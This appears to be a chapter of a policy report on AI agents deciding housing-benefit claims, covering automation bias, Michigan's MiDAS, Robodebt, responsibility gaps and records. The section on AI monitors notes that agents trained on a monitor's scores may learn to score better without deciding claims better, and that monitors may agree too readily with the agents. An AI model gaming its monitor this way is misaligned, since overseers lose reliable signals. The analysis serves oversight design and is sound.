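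Comparing the answers of several agents is an obvious way to improve the flags, but it cannot reveal errors that all the agents share. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups gave the same wrong label to 191 of 1,199 questions. Keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any label, and about a fifth of the remaining answers still differed from the human coding. The rates would be different in a benefits office, because GPT-4o is now an old model and sorting questions into broad topics leaves more room for disagreement than reading a rent from a lease.

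### Do officials defer to machines?

An official with plenty of time can also approve a wrong claim because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Green distinguishes omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from commission errors, in which they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In the housing office, an official makes an omission error if he never thinks to open an unflagged file, and a commission error if he approves 4,300 with the form open on his other screen.

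Much of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine and criminal justice. Green cites research in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override a risk score that favours release and detain the defendant, and some studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Green concludes that people are bad at telling which outputs to overrule, so they accept wrong advice and reject good advice.

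The best evidence on government officials is more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people have a special trust in machines. Participants received a prediction that contradicted other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, both in the two studies with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and in the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

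In the second study, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants in the third study showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which had happened shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results are good evidence against the claim that officials trust a machine more than a colleague. But the experiments only compared the two sources of advice, so they do not show that officials check either one well. The participants also had no backlog of cases, and they had the contradicting evidence in front of them, which an official who sees only the agents' record may not have. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), earlier studies found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase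 reliance on a system's advice, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Automation bias may therefore be more likely in an office with a large backlog.

There is little research on how people oversee agents in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, describes most of the literature as conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

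### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan conducted a rare official review of government decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used MiDAS, a computer system that was not a language model, to identify fraud and assess penalties. MiDAS made some fraud findings by itself and referred other cases to an investigator. After criticism from claimants' advocates and politicians, the agency re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

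| Original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By the computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed fraud findings far less often when a person was involved. That involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but the figures cannot prove this because the cases were not assigned at random. The program may have referred cases that differed from the rest, such as those with more evidence. The 44% reversal rate is also alarming, because it means the agency later withdrew almost 10,000 fraud findings despite an investigator's involvement.

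According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement were due to wage averaging. The agency had spread a person's wages for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks, so people appeared to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt relied on the same kind of averaging. A second person who works from the same averaged wages will usually reach the same wrong result. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and obtained new information. For these cases, a telephone call might have been a better check than another look at the file.

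A claimant could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers were often reluctant to do this, so some of those findings may have been unproven rather than false. The agency was reviewing its own conduct, which is a reason for caution about its account of the errors.

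The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from an earlier state review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats it as the system's error rate and reports a $20 million settlement for people MiDAS harmed. The later figure of 85% is better for findings the program made by itself, because it covers many more cases. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

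### When a rule on oversight makes matters worse

Green argues that an ineffective reviewer can leave an office worse off than having no reviewer. He says requirements for human oversight make people feel safe about flawed systems, so governments approve systems they would otherwise have rejected or repaired. He adds that these requirements shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

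His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a commercial program called COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was concerned about the program's errors and biases, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and if it has to change some in order to improve them, the court's concerns about its quality return.

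The housing office could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an adviser doubts that the eligibility agent handles shared flats correctly. The approval committee replies that officials will review flagged claims, and it approves the system on that basis instead of testing shared flats. The officials never see the woman's claim, so they miss a fault that the test would have found.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which limits how far it applies. A judge has little to compare a risk score with, because nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Checking a fact against a document, such as the rent in a lease, should be easier, provided the official has the document. Green also cites contrary evidence from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors made by the tool that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect.

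The usual ways of improving review have mixed results. According to Green, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations of a system's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong, which is a concern for an office whose agents attach a fluent justification to every claim. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the system's suggestion can help. In the housing office, the official would enter the household's income from the documents before seeing the agents' figure. This takes longer than approving an existing figure, so it needs either more staff or fewer flags.

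Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency should have to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The system should also need public review and approval. The housing office could collect such evidence without risk to tenants by running its agents on last year's claims and having officials review the results under realistic time limits. Some governments share part of Green's doubt about human review. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, the UK Cabinet Office developed a toolkit for finding hidden risks in how staff use AI because safeguards, including human oversight, can be insufficient.

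### The staff who would have to review

Agents are attractive to understaffed offices, which are also the least able to spare reviewers. If the housing office's team of seven shrinks to five, the time for each of the 500 flagged claims falls from six minutes to just over four.

The six German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed reported that employees outside the digital units generally had few digital skills, often had a very high workload, and saw overseeing imperfect digital tools as a burden. Some interviewees said they had reduced the scope of projects before showing them to compliance units. Only one knew of a body in their own organisation that was specifically responsible for AI and had formal authority.

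Schmitz and colleagues conclude that central units cannot watch agents continuously, because agents produce far more events than those units can discuss with the operating departments. They therefore want much of the oversight to move to the departments that use the agents. That makes sense because a housing official understands housing claims better than a data protection officer does, but it adds work for employees whom the interviewees described as overloaded. None of the findings measures how well anyone reviewed a case.

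Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants agents to do the work and then report back. The federal workforce shrank in 2025. The government's personnel director, quoted in IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*, said that about 317,000 people left that year and roughly 68,000 were hired.

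Rojas said agents should have minimal privileges, and he would let them run without a person only in an agency with good risk management, well-protected networks and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. Both men were discussing IT and security, so their views are weak evidence about benefit decisions. A security team that disconnects a computer by mistake can reconnect it an hour later, but a tenant evicted because of a mistaken benefit decision may not get the flat back. The argument about resources still applies to any office that has lost staff. If such an office promises that an official will review every decision, it should have to state how many minutes each review will get.

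### Reviewing by level of risk

One answer to saturation is to review fewer claims and choose them better. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people those that are irreversible, novel, uncertain or serious in their effects. They also recommend capping each reviewer's workload. If the queue exceeds the cap, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or wait for more staff. The seven officials would then still have six minutes per claim when the share of claims flagged rises to 20%, and 1,500 claims would wait until the next day. If the share stayed that high, the backlog would grow by 1,500 claims a day. This would be unfair to the tenants, but it would at least force managers to notice the shortage.

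Deciding what counts as risky is the main difficulty. The housing office flags unusually high amounts, which protects its budget. A wrong refusal doesn't hurt the budget, but the tenant may lose her home. If the office refuses 15% of claims and has officials review every refusal, they would review 1,500 claims a day, which would take about 21 people a total of 150 hours. One of them would see the woman's claim. Choosing claims for review by outcome is safer than choosing them by an agent's reported confidence, because an agent that misreads a claim may be very confident, but the system still records the refusal.

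This rule would miss the couples who receive full benefit because the tax register was offline. To find errors that no rule covers, the office can also review a random sample of the claims that nobody would otherwise open. If 5% of claims are flagged and the flags are no better than chance, 200 of the remaining claims would contain about 19 errors. Reviewing them takes 20 hours a day and corrects very little, but after one day the office would know that roughly one claim in ten is wrong. The officials reviewing the sample would have to start from the original documents.

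### Testing the reviewers

An office can also test whether its reviewers are checking the system's recommendations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits that look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrule the system. Approving too fast is a good warning sign. The rate of overruling is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never overrules a very accurate system may be doing the job properly. If the agents are right on 99% of flagged claims, seven careful officials would overrule five claims a day between them, and it would take weeks to distinguish a careless official from a careful one who happened to receive few errors. A quota for overruling would be worse, since officials could meet it by rejecting correct results.

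Planted errors avoid this problem because the office already knows the right answers. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting invented failures into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the office plants ten a day, which takes an hour of review time. If the officials catch 12 of the first 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. After a month, with 120 of 200 caught, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The office can then compare the rate on a quiet day with the rate when each claim gets 90 seconds. Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases, which experts first decide with plenty of time.

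Where the office plants the errors determines what it tests. A faulty record placed directly in the review queue tests only the official. An invented application from a brother and sister, submitted at intake, also tests whether the orchestrator flags the claim. The office would have to mark such applications in the payment system so that no money goes out, and hide the mark from the agents and reviewers.

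Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. In Michigan, planted cases based on averaged wages would have reinforced the agency's mistake, because the people who wrote them would have thought averaging was correct.

### AI monitors

The office could also have another AI agent monitor the five that process claims. The monitor can read every file without tiring and could make much better use of the officials' time. Suppose it flags 60% of the 960 wrong claims and 10% of the 9,040 correct ones. That makes 1,480 flagged claims, of which 576 are wrong. The seven officials can review only 500 of these, but a random 500 would contain about 195 errors, four times as many as if the flags were no better than chance. Reviewing every flagged claim would take 21 officials.

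The 60% is an assumption, and it could be far too high if the monitor runs on the same model as the agents and misses the same errors. Reid and colleagues warn that AI evaluators may agree too readily with the agents they evaluate. If a developer uses the monitor's scores to train the agents, the agents may also learn to score better without deciding claims any better. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and managers could easily mistake that for progress.

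A monitor is more useful if it reads different material from the agents as well as using a different model. It could receive the application form and the lease, but not the agents' record or reasoning, and work out for itself who is in the household. The agency can then plant errors to measure how many of the agents' mistakes the monitor finds. Some checks do not need a language model. A few lines of code could flag every refusal where the applicant wrote something in the free-text box. This would flag many claims that the agents had decided correctly, but it would also catch the woman's, because the rule does not depend on interpreting what she wrote.

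## Who is responsible when many officials and agents contribute

Suppose neither a monitor nor an official catches the mistake, and the woman who shares a flat with her brother falls behind with her rent. She asks the housing-benefit office who is responsible. She may want to know what caused the refusal, who is to blame, who must pay her, or who has to explain it, and each of these questions can have a different answer.

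### Four senses of responsibility

The usual test of causal contribution is whether the refusal would have happened without a given act or event. By this test, the intake agent contributed by leaving the brother out of its record, and the evidence agent contributed by adding his salary to hers. So did the designer who gave the record no field for relationships, and the tax register, which supplied a correct figure. The test is known to miss some contributors. If two agents had independently misread the household, removing either one would not have prevented the refusal, yet both would have contributed.

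On most accounts, people who cause a harm deserve moral blame only if they knew or should have known that they might cause it, and could have acted differently. The designer deserves some blame if a colleague warned him about people who share flats, and much less if nobody did.

Legal liability is a duty under the law to compensate someone or bear a penalty. Liability and blame do not always coincide. A statute can require the office to pay arrears regardless of how the mistake arose, and a manager who ignored a warning may be blameworthy even though the tenant cannot sue him personally.

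Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and face consequences for it. If an agency refuses a tenant's request, a director who started the day after the refusal may still have to explain it to parliament, even though she had no part in it. Rystrøm and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether accountability for an AI system belongs with the official who relied on its output, the agency that deployed it or the vendor that built it. All three can be accountable if each answers for a different thing. An office that tells the tenant "the system made an error" has given a cause but has not accounted for the decision.

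### Many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they did or failed to do, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. On this view, the fact that a colleague would have done the same does not excuse an official. Thompson rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had little to do with the decision. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats the official who devised a bad plan the same as the clerk who posted the letters.

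In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers and added three more barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software owners keep their rights while disclaiming liability for failures. Government AI projects face all three. The advice to "expect some bumps" with New York's MyCity chatbot treated errors as inevitable. In its contract with the housing office, a model supplier can reserve the right to change its product but exclude liability for what the model writes.

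Agents make it harder to find out what each contributor did, because several organisations hold the evidence. For a single refusal, the housing office may have the case file, the supplier may know which version of the model ran, the tax authority may have the log of the register search, and a consultancy may have the history of the agents' instructions. Each can delete its records on its own schedule. In FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*, Jason Truppi, a former FBI agent who founded the company ForceMetrics, claims without citing a survey that most agencies cannot consistently reconstruct how an AI system produced an output, which data it accessed and which permissions allowed it to do so.

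Shared accounts hide who authorised an action. When clerks entered payments, the system recorded which clerk had changed a tenant's bank details. If the five agents and the orchestrator use one service account, the log lists all 50,000 daily tasks under the same user. An auditor can see that the account changed the details at 10.42, but cannot tell which agent did it or which official had approved the instruction.

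Even complete records would not single anyone out if the harm had no decisive step and came from several actions that were each reasonable.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can know how it will behave and can control it.
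2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does, however careful they are.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. So when such a machine causes harm that nobody could predict or control, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

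Matthias's argument about prediction needs some adjustment for the housing office, because he was concerned with machines whose rules change as they operate. The model behind a language-model agent normally stays the same until the supplier replaces it. Its output on a particular claim is still hard to predict, but the office can measure how often claims go wrong.

That possibility weakens the claim about control. People are usually responsible for risks they knowingly create, even if they cannot tell who will suffer. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes does not know which one will crash. If the housing office's tests show that about 960 of its 10,000 daily claims will contain an error, the director cannot name the tenants affected, but she knows there will be some. She can switch the agents off, and she is responsible for choosing to deploy them and for deciding how many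 officials would review their work.

Other philosophers have questioned the responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking for reasons or imposing a sanction, so a case that rules out one may still allow another. Peter Königs (2022) challenges those who believe in the gap to specify when it occurs and explain why it would be so bad.

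A defender of Matthias can reply by describing a more careful office. Suppose the office tested the agents thoroughly, found that they made fewer mistakes than its officials and arranged proper reviews, but still refused one entitled tenant in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Taking the risk was reasonable, so the director deserves no blame. A careless clerk who made the same mistake would have been to blame, so replacing the clerk with agents leaves the same harm with nobody to blame for it.

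This reply succeeds for moral blame, as it would for any accident that happens despite reasonable care. It does not rule out liability or accountability, because the law can assign both without fault, and the tenant can still receive her money and an explanation. The reply also excuses less than it seems to, because a harm is foreseeable if ordinary testing would have exposed the fault, as it would have when the office recorded weekly rents as monthly ones.

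### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had very little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly manually after the autopilot disconnected.

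In the housing office, the person most likely to be held responsible is an official who approved the refusal of a flagged claim. The log shows his name and when he clicked. Internal investigators can confirm within an hour that he approved the refusal, but may need weeks to find out why the record omitted the brother. If he had 90 seconds to review the claim and could not see the application form, disciplining him would punish him for how his managers organised the work.

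Elish's idea can be misused to excuse careless operators. An official who had enough time and the form on his screen, but approved 40 refusals without reading any, did have control. An inquiry should therefore establish what a person could see and do before it considers what he did wrong. Elish's examples come largely from transport and industry. They explain how blame can fall on the wrong person, but they cannot show how often this happens in benefits offices.

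### How Robodebt raised its debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case of many people contributing to a failure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses, received more than 958,000 government documents and made 57 recommendations. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface and overview of the commission's report, which describe how the scheme worked and who knew about its flaws.

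The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and legislation. An automated system compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people declared while on benefits. If the figures differed, DHS told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not respond, could not explain it or only confirmed the annual figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Whenever the average for a fortnight was above the amount a person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the person as overpaid. DHS then demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

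Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the second half. He truthfully declared no income for those last 13 fortnights. Averaging his A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights put his income at A$1,000 in each, so he appeared to have hidden A$13,000.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, selecting those where an overpayment seemed especially likely, and had asked employers for details if necessary. From September 2016 DHS sent out 20,000 notices a week. Some concerned income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging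 against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had completed the online process.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### Who had been warned

The warnings began before the scheme did. The table follows the royal commission's account in the Tasmanian Times.

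| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers and policy staff advised that averaging might not fit the law and could produce wrong debts | A brief to ministers in February 2015 mentioned the need for legislation, but the proposal to cabinet said that none was needed and left out averaging |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
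| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked about the scheme's legality | DSS gave him an untrue explanation of its 2014 advice, and his report did not question the legal basis |
| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging could not prove them | DHS corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors said in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
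| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government changed course in November |

Several of these bodies relied on one another. The Ombudsman depended on explanations from the departments, and DHS staff contributed a good deal to his report of April 2017. Ministers and officials then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful, treating their own departments' claims as independent confirmation. A housing office makes the same mistake when it takes two matching registers as separate evidence, although one was copied from the other.

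Officials in one department could also believe different things at the same time. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), two DSS officials at first thought that averaging required new legislation but changed their minds in March 2015, while a third, Serena Wilson, believed for a while that the scheme would not use averaging at all. The earlier royal commission had found it not credible that anyone closely involved could have believed that the proposal no longer included averaging or no longer required new legislation. The later inquiry held its own hearings, but most of the additional documents it obtained from the two departments duplicated material it already had. Two careful investigations can differ about what people knew, even with abundant written evidence.

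### Findings about individuals

In a sealed chapter, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which initially decided to take no action. An inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a new decision led to an investigation. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence and the law barred the use of key admissions in criminal proceedings.

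The commission concluded that the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, the minister who had signed the February 2015 brief and later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, a former head of DHS. The commission still agreed with many of the criticisms of serious maladministration, but said that maladministration is legally distinct from corruption.

A separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission applied the public service's code of conduct. It found that Campbell had breached the code 12 times and that Renée Leon, another former head of DHS, had also breached it. Information Age's *Failure of government* reports another 72 breaches by ten unnamed officials. Neither Campbell nor Leon could be penalised, because both had left the service. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* explains that the royal commission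 had referred only current employees for these inquiries, since only they could face sanctions. Parliament changed the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could also investigate former agency heads.

The Commonwealth was legally liable for compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants received about A$112 million in 2022 under an earlier settlement, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new settlement averages A$3,800 each. The judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), lists "ministerial incompetence" and misfeasance in public office among its subjects. An official commits misfeasance only if they know that an act is unlawful or are recklessly indifferent to whether it is. Approving a settlement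 does not establish that any particular person met that test.

The attorney-general declared the investigations into robodebt complete only after the corruption findings in 2026, eleven years after a cabinet committee approved the scheme, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

Robodebt is good evidence of how organisations affect officials' conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributes Withnell's conduct partly to his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a superior. An office with these problems would still have them after installing AI agents.

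Robodebt is much weaker evidence about AI agents. Averaging was a fixed calculation that anyone could repeat by hand, and lawyers had identified the flaw before the first debt notice went out, so the scheme lacked the unpredictability that Matthias's argument depends on. The investigators mostly had to establish what people had known and intended, and they could question those people. With agents, the sequence of events may also be in doubt. Robodebt is also not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, because the findings against named individuals concerned senior officials who had considerable control.

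### One refusal with four possible causes

A night porter earns 1,700 a month, and his employer also refunds 450 in travel costs. The income limit for housing benefit is 2,000, and the law does not count refunded expenses as income. The imaginary office counts them anyway, arrives at 2,150 and refuses his claim.

The cause may be a faulty prompt in which an engineer told the eligibility agent to count "all payments from an employer". Or the prompt may exclude expenses and have worked for months, until the supplier replaced the model with a version that uses the total at the bottom of the payslip. Or the tax authority may have wrongly listed the 450 as wages, and the evidence agent copied the entry.

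The porter may also have lost his benefit without anyone making a mistake. The payslip lists only "additional payment 450". The evidence agent asks the employer what this was and allows five working days for an answer, the office's normal period. After that, the orchestrator moves the claim on because tenants need prompt decisions. The eligibility agent counts unexplained payments as income, a reasonable precaution against hidden wages. The employer replies on the sixth day. Each of these rules is defensible, but if any one of them had been different, the porter would have received his benefit.

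| Cause | Who answers to the claimant? | Who answers to a court? | Who answers to parliament? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty prompt | The housing office | The housing office | The housing minister, on who compared the prompt with the law |
| Supplier's model update | The housing office | The housing office, which may then claim against the supplier | The housing minister, on why the contract allowed an untested change |
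| Tax authority's data | The housing office for the refusal, the tax authority for its entry | Each authority for its own decision | Both ministers |
| No single fault | The housing office | The housing office | The housing minister, on the combined effect of the rules |

The porter should be able to deal with the housing office whatever caused the mistake. The office issued the refusal and can reverse it, while he has no contract with the supplier and cannot see the logs. If he first had to find out what went wrong, the office would benefit from its own complexity. The office chose to rely on the register, so it should answer to him even when the tax authority made the mistake, though this may seem unfair. The two authorities can settle the cost between themselves after the porter has paid his rent. He also needs to know about the faulty tax entry, because it could affect him elsewhere.

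A court reviewing the refusal would usually ask whether the office applied the law correctly. Counting refunded expenses was wrong, whether an engineer or a new model caused it. The case without a single fault is harder, because a court confined to questions of law might find that the office acted lawfully on the evidence it had, while a tribunal that can reconsider the facts would accept the employer's late reply. The cause matters more if the porter claims damages beyond his arrears, because many legal systems then require proof of fault. It also matters if the office tries to recover money from the supplier, since a contract that permits updates without notice may leave the office with no claim.

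Parliament will want to know how many other people the office refused and how many tenants are owed money. The minister cannot answer without knowing the cause. Suppose the fault affects 100 claims a day. If it was in the prompt from the beginning and the system has run for 200 working days, the office has to reopen 20,000 claims. If it came with a model update ten working days ago, the office has to reopen only 1,000.

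Whether individuals deserve blame is a separate question. If the engineer who wrote "all payments" had no legal training and no lawyer to ask, more of the blame belongs to the manager who arranged the work that way. In the porter's case, where there was no single fault, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the refusal. But once the director knows how the three rules combine, she can be blamed for the next refusal if she leaves them unchanged.

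### Naming an owner in advance

An office can partly settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong by naming an accountable owner. The owner would have to explain the system's decisions and make sure that the office corrects the system's errors. This person should be responsible for the whole system, because if each agent had a separate owner, nobody would answer for failures that arise between agents.

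One objection to naming her is that she may lack control. She cannot inspect the supplier's model, correct the tax register or hire more reviewers without a budget. Naming her might only make a more senior official the moral crumple zone, blamed for failures over which she had little control.

Robodebt supports this objection. Australian ministers were already expected to take full responsibility for proposals submitted to cabinet in their names. But Morrison's portfolio put forward 51 proposals for the 2015–16 budget, and the cabinet committee sat for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Its members worked mainly from finance department summaries and trusted the departments that had signed off the details. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a minister is ultimately responsible for a defective proposal, even without any personal failing. Making a minister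 formally responsible did not stop the scheme or settle who was to blame.

The objection is convincing against blaming owners automatically, but much less so against requiring them to explain what happened. An owner who cannot correct the tax register can still tell parliament when she learned of the problem and whom she told. The office can also give her more control, such as the power to suspend the agents without asking a superior and the right to reject a data source. The contract could require the supplier to announce model changes and keep the old version available until the office has tested the new one.

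Some risks will still be outside her control. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations recognise the limits of their control, and their framework identifies who can act on each risk. The housing office could attach a list of these risks, and who can act on each, to the owner's appointment. She would answer for the prompts, the rules and the connections between agents, and the tax authority's owner would answer for its register. Any risk that nobody on the list can control would go to the minister, who would have to assign it to someone or accept it in writing. If an owner is later questioned about a fault, the list will show whether she had the means to prevent it.

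Owners also have a motive to hide faults they will have to answer for. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Wilson supported the claim that Robodebt was lawful instead of telling the Ombudsman everything that had happened. So an owner should not hold the only copy of the records or audit her own system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions. It also wanted agencies to let outside experts examine their business rules and algorithms.

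### Records that separate the causes

An owner can explain little without evidence of what the agents did. For every action, the agents' software could record the case number, the agent, the versions of its model and instructions, the source of each figure, the time, and the official post under whose authority the agent acted. Recording which agent acted would require each agent to have its own user account.

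With these records, the office could distinguish the four possible causes of the porter's refusal. A faulty prompt would appear in the saved instructions. If similar claims went through correctly until the model version changed, the update would be the likely cause. The office could check this by running the old and new models on the same payslips, if the supplier still offered the old one. The records would also trace the 450 to the tax register and show that the employer's answer came a day after the decision.

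At 50,000 pieces of work a day, this produces 12.5 million entries in a year of 250 working days. Many contain personal data, so keeping all of them for the eleven years that Robodebt took would be hard to justify. The office could keep the instructions and version histories for that long, since they don't need to mention any tenant. It could delete the case entries once the tenant can no longer appeal and the office can no longer reclaim money. An inquiry after eleven years could still establish which rules the agents had followed, but not what happened to each tenant.

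Logs of this kind record what agents did but little about what people knew. In Robodebt, important human records were incomplete. The solicitors' 2018 draft never became a formal opinion, and the government never took delivery of a critical report it had commissioned from the consultancy PwC. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they had not. It also called for standards on documenting important decisions and discussions. The housing office needs a similar rule for warnings about its agents. If a tester reports that the eligibility agent counts refunded expenses as income, the file should show who received the report, when they received it, and what they decided to do.

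## How claimants, officials and suppliers change once agents are in place

Even complete records of what agents do don't show how people respond to the agents. When applying becomes easy, more tenants apply. Officials forget how to do work they no longer do, and suppliers change or withdraw the models an office relies on. Tests before approval rarely reveal these responses.

### Cheap claims and appeals

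Paperwork limits demand for public services. A tenant has to find out that housing benefit exists, work out whether she qualifies, collect her payslips and lease, and explain her case again to each new official. An AI agent can take over much of this. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could have written and submitted his council tax appeal for about 12p.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. They searched 12 countries and kept a case only if the affected body or a reputable outside source attributed the surge to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met the criteria, and officials blamed AI in 58 of those.

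Requests became longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

British figures show a similar pattern. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, quotes the head of an association of council lawyers as saying that complaints used to run to about two pages and are now around ten times as long. New employment tribunal claims by individuals rose 28% in a year, to 14,000 between April and June. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. In the US, Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports that federal court filings by non-prisoners without lawyers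 were 62% higher in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2019.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The American comparison starts three years before ChatGPT appeared, and some of the series that Schmitz and colleagues collected were already rising when it did. Their method also depends on what officials notice. Officials can easily spot AI's help in a rambling letter full of irrelevant case law, but a short online form looks the same whoever filled it in. The housing office, whose form consists mostly of structured fields, might therefore receive thousands of AI-assisted claims without anyone noticing. In 87% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues studied, AI had helped to write legal-sounding text, which people then submitted themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own to submit requests.

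The strain so far is also smaller than some coverage suggests. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports a warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity. The underlying paper describes the observed effects as moderate and does not predict a severe operational risk, because governments have managed earlier surges by making it harder to apply.

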